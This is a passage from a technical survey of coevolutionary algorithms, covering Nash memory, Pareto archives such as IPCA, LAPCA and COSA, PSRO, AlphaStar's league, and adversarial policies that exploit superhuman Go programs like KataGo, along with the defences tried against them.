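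The memory may also become too large. The buffer *M* has a size limit, but the guarantee holds only if *N* can grow without limit. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 1,001 options, where each beats exactly half of the others, the only equilibrium is to play them all equally often. The memory then has to store all 1,001 options and the results of 500,500 pairings. Manning (2010), in *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function*, identified unlimited size as an obstacle in complex games and used a limited memory for Othello.

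Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium may not be a good result. Wang gives the standard example of a couple choosing between a football match and an opera. The man gets 3 and the woman 2 if both go to the football, the payoffs are reversed if both go to the opera, and neither gets anything if they go separately. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, and so is a mixture in which each chooses their own favourite 60% of the time. With the mixture, they meet only 48% of the time and each averages 1.2, less than either would get from always meeting at the same place. This is a mediocre stable state, and an archive that accepts any Nash equilibrium can get stuck in it.

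### Keeping an equilibrium without a memory

Many coevolutionary algorithms have no separate memory, so a solution survives only if the population keeps reproducing it. Benford and Lehre's work on strict Nash equilibria showed that too much mutation can destroy a solution, and it gives exact limits for different kinds of selection.

Let γ be the share of pairs, made of one strategy from each population, that are at the equilibrium, and let *q* be the probability that mutation leaves both members of a pair unchanged. Benford and Lehre prove that no selection method can reliably maintain this share if *q* is below γ. Even if selection picked an equilibrium pair every time, mutation would leave only a fraction *q* of them intact.

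Practical selection methods face a stricter limit on mutation when the equilibrium is rare. If a method chooses each parent from *k* randomly drawn strategies, it can multiply the share of a rare strategy by at most *k*, and the share of a pair by at most *k*². Mutation must leave at least 1/*k*² of the pairs unchanged, or the equilibrium almost disappears. With *k* = 2, at least a quarter must stay unchanged, which allows an average of at most about 0.69 changed bits per string. Lehre and colleagues give the same figure, ln 2, for the mutation rate above which Lehre's population-based algorithm needs exponential time.

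Larger samples allow more mutation. One method that Benford and Lehre analyse draws *k* strategies from one population and *l* from the other, and selects whichever of the *k* has the best worst result. In a zero-sum game with a strict equilibrium, an equilibrium strategy always wins if the sample includes one from each side. The population then keeps a share γ of equilibrium pairs, with very high probability, if

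*q* > γ / {[1 − (1 − γ)^*k*] [1 − (1 − γ)^*l*]}.

For γ = 1/4, the formula gives these limits:

| Strategies drawn from each side | Pairs that mutation must leave unchanged | Most changed bits per string, on average | Games per selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 9 |
| 5 | 43% | 0.42 | 25 |
| 10 | 28% | 0.64 | 100 |

With ten draws the requirement is already close to the absolute limit of 25%, but each selection takes 100 games.

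Benford and Lehre tested the theory on three zero-sum games with known equilibria, using 10,000 strategies on each side. The mutation rates at which populations began to lose the equilibrium fell between the proven limits in every case. Each run allowed 400,000 payoff evaluations, enough for at most 40 generations at that population size. The runs could therefore show a rapid loss of the equilibrium, but they were too short to confirm that a population keeps it for an exponentially long time.

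The theory also connects stability to regret, which is how much more a player would have gained by always using the single strategy that turned out to be best. If an algorithm quickly reaches an equilibrium from any starting point and then keeps it, its average regret becomes very small as the population grows.

However, a newly discovered equilibrium normally starts as a single copy, and the general guarantees apply only once it has spread to a substantial share of the population. Benford and Lehre leave open how to design an algorithm that guarantees this growth from one copy. The Nash memory avoids the problem because its stored strategies do not mutate. It also handles games such as rock-paper-scissors, which have no strict equilibrium to which these theorems could apply.

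### Scoring against a marker

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* steadies the evaluation with fewer resources by storing one opponent, called the marker, instead of a mixture. The paper tested the method on rock-paper-scissors and two larger games of the same kind. It measured how far the final probabilities were from the equilibrium using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match.

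| Number of options | Final distance without marker | Final distance with marker | Share of initial distance removed with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.0005 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.0043 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.0114 | 0.0108 | 4% |

Without the marker, the same search moved away from the equilibrium in all three games. The marker clearly helps with cycling in the small game, but most of the benefit is gone once a game has 1,000 options, even with a budget of 20 million evaluations. At that size, a rival method, policy-space response oracles, finished about ten times closer to the equilibrium.

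The marker made little difference in two games that reward players for coordinating. Both versions reached almost perfect coordination in one, and the version without a marker did slightly better in the other. The paper's own results do not support its broad claim that only its method combines precision with strong convergence in every domain.

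## Pareto archives: keeping the tests that tell candidates apart

The Nash memory scores a new strategy by its average payoff against the stored mixture. An average can hide what a candidate is good at. Two chess players who each win half their games get the same score, even if one wins by quick attacks and the other in long endgames, and selection on the score alone may lose either skill. In *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2010) consider combining results in this way one of the causes of overspecialisation, cycling and disengagement.

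In 2001 Ficici and Pollack, and separately Noble and Watson, proposed Pareto coevolution, which treats each test as a separate objective. An engineer might similarly compare bridges on cost, weight and strength without combining the three into one figure.

Jaśkowski's 2011 thesis also describes a way to avoid totals when all players play the same game. A few randomly drawn players play a knockout tournament and the winner becomes a parent, so no player gets a score. If the game is transitive, this works exactly like ordinary evolution.

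### Three candidates and three tests

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Candidate B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B each dominate C, but neither dominates the other, so Pareto selection keeps both and can drop C.

All three candidates pass Test 1, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Removing it leaves the rows 10, 01 and 00 and changes none of the comparisons. Tests 2 and 3 are both needed. Without Test 3, A would appear to dominate B, and the search could lose B, the only candidate that passes Test 3.

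Discarding Test 1 is safe only while these are the only candidates. Suppose a mutation produces a candidate that passes Tests 2 and 3 but fails Test 1. Without Test 1, the new candidate appears to dominate all the others, even though each of them passes Test 1.

### Rewarding tests for distinctions

Hillis rewarded his lists for defeating networks, whereas Pareto coevolution rewards a test for the distinctions it makes between candidates. If *k* of *n* candidates pass a test, it separates each of the *k* from each of the *n* − *k* that fail, which gives *k*(*n* − *k*) distinctions. With 20 candidates, the two kinds of reward compare as follows.

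| Candidates that pass | Reward for defeats | Reward for distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier example of disengagement, 17 of 20 tests defeated every candidate and so had the highest scores. Under the new reward those 17 score zero, so selection favours the three useful tests. Reduced virulence also favours tests of medium difficulty, but it requires someone to choose a setting. Neither method helps once every test defeats every candidate.

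A simple count has a weakness of its own. Many tests may make the same few distinctions and crowd out the only test that makes a different one. Yo and de Jong tried a remedy in their density-classification experiment, the one with only 512 possible tests. They compared four ways of scoring:

- the share of encounters won
- the share won, with encounters weighted by difficulty
- 70% share won and 30% number of distinctions
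- the same mixture, but with the credit for each distinction split among the tests that make it

The last method works like competitive fitness sharing but rewards distinctions instead of wins, so a test gets full credit for separating B from A if no other test does. Yo and de Jong scored candidates the same way, by how well they separated the tests.

The last method found the best candidates, and its scores agreed most closely with true quality. It improved about as fast per generation as testing every candidate on all 512 tests, with an eighth as many verdicts. Some of the reported p-values are below 10⁻⁶⁰, but they exaggerate the certainty because they were calculated as if successive generations of the same ten runs were independent evidence. Wins made up 70% of the score throughout, so the experiment does not show how well distinctions would work alone.

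The results were less favourable on a second problem, deciding whether six bits contain an odd number of ones. Splitting the credit for distinctions was again the best of the four methods, but ordinary evolution with complete testing did better than all four. Yo and de Jong note that other researchers had already tuned the settings for ordinary evolution on this problem. They also suspect that their coevolutionary set-up, which treated both populations alike, did not suit a problem where candidates are programs and tests are strings of bits.

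### Ideal evaluation

De Jong and Pollack asked how many tests a search needs to make its comparisons as good as they can be. They gave an answer in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003) and expanded it in 2004. They assume that each candidate has underlying abilities that the algorithm cannot observe, such as opening and endgame skill in chess. An ideal evaluation would prefer candidate *a* to candidate *b* if *a* Pareto-dominates *b* on these abilities.

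De Jong and Pollack require the verdicts to reflect these abilities, meaning that *a* does better than *b* on some possible test if and only if *a* exceeds *b* in at least one ability.

They call a set of tests complete for a group of candidates if it makes every distinction between them that any possible test could make. In symbols, for any *a* and *b* in the group, if some possible test *t* has *g*(*a*, *t*) > *g*(*b*, *t*), then some test in the set does too. They prove that Pareto dominance on a complete set gives the same preferences as the ideal evaluation.

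Suppose *a* dominates *b* on the complete set. If *b* were better than *a* in some ability, some possible test would show it, and so would some test in the set. But *b* does not beat *a* on any test in the set, so *b* is not better in any ability. Because *a* beats *b* on at least one test, *a* is better in at least one ability. The other direction follows in the same way.

A complete set can also be small. A group of *n* candidates has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, and one test per pair is enough. Fifty candidates therefore never need more than 2,450 tests, however many are possible. Those tests may still be hard to find. A search that has some chance of generating every possible test, and keeps each one that makes a new distinction, will eventually complete the set, but there is no limit on how long this takes. New candidates may require new tests.

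If we define the abilities as the results on all possible tests, the requirement holds automatically. The theorem then means that a small set of tests can replace the full set, which is how de Jong describes it in the essay *The challenge of accurate evaluation*. The theorem doesn't establish whether the tests measure anything worth improving.

Errors in the verdicts are a more serious problem. Suppose a faulty judge decides each candidate's result on one test by tossing a coin. About half the candidates will pass, so with 20 candidates the test makes an average of 95 distinctions out of a possible 100. A scheme that rewards distinctions would score this worthless test almost as highly as the best possible one.

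### Recovering hidden abilities

De Jong and Pollack based an algorithm called DELPHI on the theorem. A new candidate can replace an old one only if it dominates the old one on the current tests. A mutated test can replace only its parent, and only if it makes every distinction between candidates that the parent makes and at least one more.

They tried it on number games, including a version of Compare-on-One with five numbers per player. Mutation was biased downward, so 86% of mutations that raised one number lowered another, usually by more. They measured progress by a candidate's lowest number, which stops rising when candidates overspecialise.

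Only DELPHI and a close variant kept raising the candidates' lowest number. In both, a test competed only with its own offspring. When a new test could replace any test that it dominated, the search neglected some of the numbers and the lowest one fell. The search here therefore had to preserve different kinds of test as well as reward distinctions.

In another experiment, de Jong and Pollack hid the abilities from the search by rotating the game's axes by 30 degrees. Each player had two numbers that mutation could change, and each ability became a mixture of both. The tests still lined up approximately along the two hidden axes, and candidates improved evenly on both. The algorithm had found the underlying objectives from verdicts alone, though this game had only two objectives.

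### IPCA never discards a test

DELPHI gets stuck when improvement requires exploration first. De Jong showed this in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (2004) by rounding every number down to a multiple of 0.25 before each contest, so that (0.23, 0.30, 0.47) counted as (0, 0.25, 0.25). Most small changes then had no effect on the outcome of any contest. DELPHI failed on this version because it accepts only candidates that dominate an existing one.

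The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive, or IPCA, is more permissive. It counts a new candidate as useful if no stored candidate dominates it or has identical results. Each update has four steps:

1. The search supplies new candidates and tests.
2. The archive adds any new tests that it needs to show that a new candidate is useful.
3. It adds the useful candidates.
4. It removes candidates that others now dominate, but it keeps every test.

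De Jong uses a small example to show why removing tests is dangerous. An archive holds one candidate, which passes Test A and fails Test B. B seems harder, so a rule that keeps only undominated tests discards A. The next candidate passes B and fails A. It beats the old candidate on B, the only remaining test, and replaces it, so the archive no longer has a candidate that passes A.

IPCA guarantees monotonic progress for the Pareto-optimal set. Once a stored candidate passes a group of stored tests, the archive will always contain at least one candidate that passes all of them, because a candidate is removed only when another does at least as well on every stored test, and tests are never removed. If there are finitely many candidates and tests, and the search can generate all of them, the archive eventually reaches the true Pareto-optimal set.

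De Jong ran IPCA 50 times on the rounded game, with three numbers per player and mutations biased downward. The lowest number kept rising over 10,000 generations. The same search without the archive got worse, and so did a conventional search in which tests were rewarded for defeating candidates. Without rounding, IPCA also made steady progress, but more slowly than DELPHI.

### LAPCA limits the archive and loses the guarantee

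IPCA's candidate archive stayed small in these runs, while its test archive kept growing. De Jong's Layered Pareto-Coevolution Archive, or LAPCA, also discards tests. It sorts candidates into layers. The first layer contains the undominated candidates, the second contains those that would be undominated without the first layer, and so on. LAPCA keeps a fixed number of layers and enough tests to separate candidates in the same layer or in neighbouring ones.

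De Jong proved that no number of layers is enough to prevent forgetting. This example, based on that proof, uses two layers. The first of three candidates passes Test 1, the second passes Tests 1 and 2, and the third passes Tests 1 to 3. Two more candidates then arrive, each with a new test.

| Event | Candidates kept | Tests kept |
|---|---|---|
| P passes 1, Q passes 1 and 2, R passes 1, 2 and 3 | R, Q | 3 |
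| S arrives and passes 3 and 4 | S, R | 4 |
| T arrives and passes 4 and 5 | T, S | 5 |

Q and R both pass Tests 1 and 2, so those tests no longer distinguish between any candidates, and LAPCA drops them. S and T fail both tests, but no stored test shows this. By the end, no remaining candidate passes Test 1 or Test 2. If the archive had kept Test 1, S would not have appeared to dominate R. Adding more layers only delays this loss.

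This sequence is a worst case, and LAPCA did make sustained progress on the rounded game using small archives. In *Coevolution of Neural Networks Using a Layered Pareto Archive*, Monroy, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2006) went beyond number games and used LAPCA to evolve neural networks that play Pong.

### MaxSolve and the meaning of its guarantee

A Pareto archive may end up with hundreds of candidates and no rule for choosing one. A designer who wants the candidate with the best average can use an archive built for that goal. MaxSolve, which de Jong introduced in 2005, guarantees monotonic progress for maximum expected utility. Roughly, it keeps the candidates that pass the most known tests, together with every test that at least one of them passes. On an abstract test problem, MaxSolve was more efficient than IPCA for a range of settings.

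The guarantee and Ficici's result can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Ficici showed that conventional coevolution's solution concept does not ensure steady improvement, even if the algorithm keeps everything it finds. In an invented example that shows how the two fit together, the search discovers nine tests in three stages, and the archive has room for both candidates.

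| Known tests | X passes | Y passes | Reported solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | X |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | Y |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | X |

The number of known tests that the reported solution passes rises from 3 to 4 to 5. Progress by this measure is monotonic, because the archive keeps every test that its best candidate passes. But the reported solution changes from X to Y and back to X, which Ficici's stricter standard rules out. If these nine tests are the only ones possible, the change to Y made the reported solution worse. MaxSolve therefore protects against forgetting but not against an unrepresentative sample of tests.

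### The cost of many objectives

Every new candidate must be run on the stored tests, so a large archive leaves less computing time for the search itself. Dominance also becomes rare as the number of tests grows. If two candidates each pass any given test with probability 1/2, independently, the probability that one dominates the other on *n* tests is 2[(3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ]. This is 11% for 10 tests, 0.6% for 20 and about one in a million for 50. Almost every candidate is then undominated, so Pareto comparison provides very little basis for selecting among them.

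In real problems, many tests check the same skill at different levels, so a candidate that passes the hard version also passes the easy one. In 2004 Bucci, Pollack and de Jong proposed arranging such tests along a common axis in order of difficulty. A candidate's position on the axis is the hardest test it passes. A set of axes is correct if comparing candidates' positions gives the same dominance relations as comparing their results on all the tests.

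The game of Nim with piles of one and three sticks has 144 strategies. Merging strategies with identical results leaves six first-player strategies as candidates and nine second-player strategies as tests. Jaśkowski and Krawiec show that two axes, one with three tests and the other with one, preserve every comparison between candidates, so four of the nine tests are enough.

Jaśkowski and Krawiec proved in 2011 that finding the smallest correct set of axes is NP-hard. A fast method sorts all the tests into as few chains of increasing difficulty as possible and uses each chain as an axis. The resulting set is correct but not always the smallest; for Nim it has three axes, though two are enough. Liskowski and Krawiec later used a heuristic to compress the verdicts into a few objectives during the search.

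Jaśkowski and Krawiec built the fast method into the Coordinate System Archive, or COSA. COSA usually keeps one test from each axis and adds the few tests and candidates needed to preserve the other comparisons. They compared it with IPCA and LAPCA on Compare-on-One, with ten runs per method and a million contests per run. The table gives the average number of generations each method completed.

| Numbers per player | COSA | IPCA | LAPCA, 3 layers | LAPCA, 10 layers |
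|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 981 | 408 | 915 | 488 |
| 3 | 928 | 344 | 381 | 51 |
| 5 | 706 | 345 | 105 | 41 |

With five numbers, LAPCA used so many contests on its archive that the ten-layer version completed only 41 generations. COSA raised the lowest number the most in all three games, while IPCA and LAPCA made no substantial progress on it with five numbers. COSA also scored highest on a measure of how many possible tests the best candidate would pass.

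The game suits COSA unusually well because it consists of a few independent skills that fit on axes. When COSA chooses which tests to keep, it also gives priority to candidates with the highest scores on their weakest skill, a criterion close to the main performance measure. Jaśkowski and Krawiec leave open whether real problems resemble this game.

Their results also conflict with an earlier study by de Jong, in which LAPCA did better than IPCA on a similar game. They suspect this happened because their search did not use crossover, which caused LAPCA's layers to fill up with undominated candidates. Which archive does better may thus depend on the search that supplies it.

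### Free lunches in coevolution

Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem shows that any two ordinary search methods that never repeat a measurement perform equally well when averaged over all possible scoring functions. One method can therefore outperform another on some problems only by doing worse on others.

Wolpert and Macready show in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that this fails when a search has to produce a champion that is judged by its worst result. A small invented example shows why. Two candidates and two tests give 16 possible tables of verdicts. A method can look at only two verdicts before it names a champion, and it succeeds if that champion passes both tests.

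One method gives both tests to the first candidate, picks it if it passes both, and otherwise picks the second. This method succeeds in 7 of the 16 tables. Another method gives Test 1 to each candidate and picks one that passes, which succeeds in only 6. Both methods make the best choice their two verdicts allow, but the first method's verdicts are more useful on average.

Suppose a candidate has met every possible opponent and its worst score is 4. If another candidate has already scored 3 against someone, its worst score can't be better than 3, so there is no reason to test it further. Wolpert and Macready argue that a method that skips such matches is more efficient, on average over all possible games, than one that plays them.

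The original theorem relies on a performance measure that depends only on the results the search has seen, but a champion's worst score also depends on games it has not yet played. Wolpert and Macready show that the theorem still holds in typical biological coevolution, where nobody picks a champion and tests it afterwards, provided that the same situation never recurs exactly.

Whether free lunches exist may therefore depend on what counts as a solution. Service and Tauritz (2008), in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, analyse algorithms by their solution concept and give a further case with free lunches. Service explains in the thesis *Co-optimization* that the algorithms being compared must use the same rule for choosing the final solution. Otherwise free lunches are trivial, because a rule that picks a bad solution even with complete information will always lose to one that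 picks a good one.

*Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution* (Service and Tauritz, 2009) proves that free lunches exist for Pareto coevolution too, and gives an algorithm that does better on average than every traditional method for problems with several objectives. Traditional methods measure each candidate on all objectives, whereas a coevolutionary algorithm can check one test at a time and stop once it has proved how two candidates compare. Suppose candidates A and B face 1,000 tests. If A passes Test 1 and fails Test 2, while B fails Test 1 and passes Test 2, those four verdicts prove that neither dominates the other, and the algorithm doesn't need the other 1,996 verdicts for that comparison.

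## StarCraft and Go: self-play at scale and the weaknesses it left

Researchers have also used coevolution on games that people play professionally, usually as self-play, in which a program improves by playing versions of itself. Most of the systems in this section date from 1998 to 2024, but they are still among the largest tests of whether remedies that work in number games also work in games too complex to analyse.

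### Backgammon by hill climbing

In 1998 Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair described a neural network that learned backgammon in about the simplest way possible. It had roughly 4,000 weights, all starting at zero. On each turn it scored every position it could reach with the current dice roll and chose the one with the highest score. In each generation, the program added random noise to the weights of the current network, the champion, to make a challenger, and the two played a few games. If the challenger won at least three out of four, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

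The small step limited the damage when a bad challenger got lucky. The games also came in pairs, with the same dice but the sides swapped, so two identical networks would always split the pair. Pollack and Blair later raised the requirement to five wins out of six and then to seven out of eight.

After 100,000 generations, the champion won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a program of moderate strength that Gerald Tesauro had released as a benchmark. Pollack and Blair were surprised that a method with no archive and only one champion had worked so well, and argued that backgammon was much of the reason. In many games, a program that plays itself can settle into a mediocre stable state. The dice make this harder in backgammon because they lead the players into new positions even if neither player explores. A player who is behind can also still win until late in the game, so a small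 improvement may show up in the results.

Tesauro replied that the player was much weaker than his 1992 networks, which had learned from self-play by temporal-difference learning rather than hill climbing. He suspected that hill climbing had found only a linear approximation to good play. So the experiment shows that simple self-challenge can avoid stagnation in a favourable game, but not that it leads to expert play. Backgammon is favourable partly because its dice force exploration, and Go and StarCraft have no dice.

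### Policy-space response oracles

In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind introduced policy-space response oracles, usually shortened to PSRO. It is an archive with a chosen solution concept, much like the Nash memory, but it finds new strategies by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. For a two-player game, it works as follows:

1. Each side starts with one strategy, such as random play.
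2. The program plays every stored strategy against every stored opponent and records the average results in a payoff table.
3. It computes a mixture of strategies for each side from the table, for example a Nash equilibrium.
4. For each side, it trains a new strategy to score as highly as possible against the other side's mixture. This is called a best response.
5. It adds the new strategies to the archive and returns to step 2.

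The rule in step 3 determines what kind of training results.

| Opponents in the mixture | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Only the newest strategy | Self-play against the latest version |
| All stored strategies equally | Fictitious play, which resembles a hall of fame |
| Nash equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle, an older method for finding equilibria |

Training against only the newest strategy can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues explain in *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) that populations following standard evolutionary dynamics can also orbit forever in two-player zero-sum games. The average over the orbit may still approach an equilibrium, even though the population at any moment does not. This is a reason to keep old strategies and mix them.

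If the game has finitely many strategies and step 4 always finds a true best response, the equilibrium version reaches an equilibrium of the full game after finitely many rounds. The process can stop when neither side's best response does better than its current mixture. But in a large game, reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best response, so, as with the Nash memory, failing to find a winning strategy does not prove that none exists.

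### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. Each plays one of three races with different units. Some plans form a loop in which each can beat the next. An early attack can defeat a player who invests everything in the economy, that player can outgrow one who builds a strong early defence, and the strong defence can defeat the early attack.

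DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019, first learned to imitate human players from nearly a million recorded games. It then improved in a league of 12 learning agents. Frozen copies of these agents were periodically added as permanent opponents, and the league eventually grew to about 900 players.

| Agents | Number | Main opponents | Return to the imitation stage |
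|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one per race | Each other and all past players | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | The main agents | After every saved copy |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | After a quarter of saved copies |

A main exploiter only had to find weaknesses in the current main agents, so it could use a trick that would fail against any other opponent. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Both kinds saved a copy of themselves once they beat all their targets in more than 70% of games, or when they reached a time limit. The main agents then had to learn to beat those copies. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that adapt to each other, calls the league a classical example of learning under pressure from many opponents.

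Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% against past players of every kind. The other 15% went to exploiters and to old main agents that they had forgotten how to beat. To choose a past player, the league used the main agent's probability *x* of beating it. It normally picked opponents in proportion to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a larger *p* puts more weight on difficult ones. A main exploiter that was losing almost every game could instead practise on earlier main agents, picked in proportion to *x*(1 − *x*). Here is how the two rules would divide games among three opponents, with *p* = 2:

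| Probability of winning | Share under (1 − *x*)² | Share under *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 76% | 21% |

The first rule concentrates on opponents that still beat the agent, so a growing archive takes up less training time than it would in a hall of fame that samples at random. The second rule favours even matches, as the reward for distinctions does in Pareto coevolution, and so protects a weak exploiter from disengagement.

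Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league separately in a smaller set-up with one map and one race. Adding both kinds of exploiter to a league of main agents raised the main agents' Elo rating from about 1,540 to about 1,820, which corresponds to winning roughly five games in six. The league as a whole also became harder to exploit.

In another comparison, which left out the exploiters, pure self-play reached almost the same rating as an equal mixture of self-play and games against past players. But its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions was 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. This forgetting would not have been visible from the rating alone. Agents that started without human games remained far weaker, so the league did not discover its range of strategies entirely by itself.

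After 44 days of training, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server. It played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it for weaknesses. Earlier versions had won all ten games against two professionals, but one of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then exploited a weakness to beat a newly trained version in a live exhibition game in January 2019. He repeatedly threatened its base with a small airborne force, and each time it pulled its whole army back to defend.

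### Real games as spinning tops

A league or archive is practical only if it doesn't have to hold too many strategies. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) proposed that many real games meet this condition. It represents a game's strategies as a spinning top, with height for skill and width for the amount of intransitivity among strategies of similar skill. The bottom contains a few very bad ways to play, and the middle contains a great many styles that beat one another in loops. The shape narrows near the top because few strategies are that good, and those mostly rank in order.

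The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, the players' early moves serve as codes, and the two codes together determine whether a player then deliberately loses. The rules allow these strategies, although nobody would play this way.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested the shape in its title by sorting strategies into layers. It found the Nash equilibrium of a set of strategies, removed the strategies used in that equilibrium, and repeated this on the rest. In games from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft, the layers were generally largest at middling skill.

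Suppose the current layer consists of three beginners who beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. If the archive holds only one, training may find the beginner who beats it, which is no progress. If the archive holds all three, a new player that beats everyone in it must come from a higher layer. So an archive that covers one whole layer guarantees a step up. By this reasoning, a search needs its largest archive at intermediate skill levels and a smaller one near the top, where plain self-play might be enough.

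The argument depends on which strategies the archive must cover. In a large game, researchers can sort only the strategies they have, and those mostly come from programs trained to play well. A strategy that loses to nearly everyone but beats the champion would not appear in that sample.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, learned Go by self-play and is far stronger than any human. Before each move, it searches possible future positions, and its search budget is the number of "visits" it makes to them. It is superhuman with as few as 64 visits.

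Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary made only legal moves, but it could run KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started from random weights and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it trained first against earlier, weaker versions. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that used more search. Predators in classical coevolution benefit similarly when they learn alongside prey that are easy to catch at first.

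The first adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training computation and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer rules its stray stones kept much of KataGo's territory from counting. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing when that could change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

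They repeated the attack on this protected version, and the new adversary used an entirely different method. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. This adversary took 14% as much computation to train as KataGo, and it also worked against the ordinary version without the passing rule.

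| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The adversary is a poor Go player, so the results form a loop in which KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary.

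Other programs share the weakness, and attackers can exploit it without access to the program's network. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. On a public server, he beat a top KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and he also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

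Wang and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that play becomes mostly transitive at high skill. The result can be reconciled with the spinning-top picture, but the picture is then no longer reassuring in practice. If a weak player reliably beats KataGo, KataGo is not at the top of the full set of strategies, however well it does against strong players. Testing it against an archive of strong players would not have revealed this weakness either.

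KataGo's results against its past versions, other programs and professionals were therefore a poor guide to how it would do against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. This conclusion is limited because KataGo was frozen and the adversary could train against it indefinitely. KataGo might have done better if it had been able to learn during the match.

### Three defences and the adversaries that beat them

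In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training KataGo to resist the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. Within months, the original adversary could hardly win. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows how newly trained adversaries fared against each one. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of the work.

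| Defended program | Type of attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
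| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| New network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and then a rule against repeating earlier positions stops KataGo from capturing a stone back. The attack took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. KataGo's developer added examples of it and of the latest ring attack to the training data in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues still found the larger ring that beat the May version.

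The experiment closest to classical coevolution ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. By the last round, each side could generally beat the opponents from all earlier rounds, which in a master tournament indicates a successful arms race. The final adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

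Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had not played any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. In Miconi's terms, the nine rounds had produced clear historical progress but much less global progress. They did give some protection. This adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack had quickly carried over to higher search budgets.

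One likely reason is that the rounds explored too few attacks. The adversaries all used rings, but these differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. People find these differences minor and defend against all the rings in much the same way, while KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately. An adversary also gains nothing from finding a second weakness once it has one that works. The attack side took 18 times as much computation as the defence, so generating a wide range of attacks this way would be computationally demanding.

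The last defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make it hard to follow a ring across the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points directly. The program played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits per move, but a trained adversary beat it in 78% of games even when the program used 65,536. They suggest that self-play may be responsible, because playing an opponent with the same strength and habits does little to make a program explore.

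### Robustness since 2025

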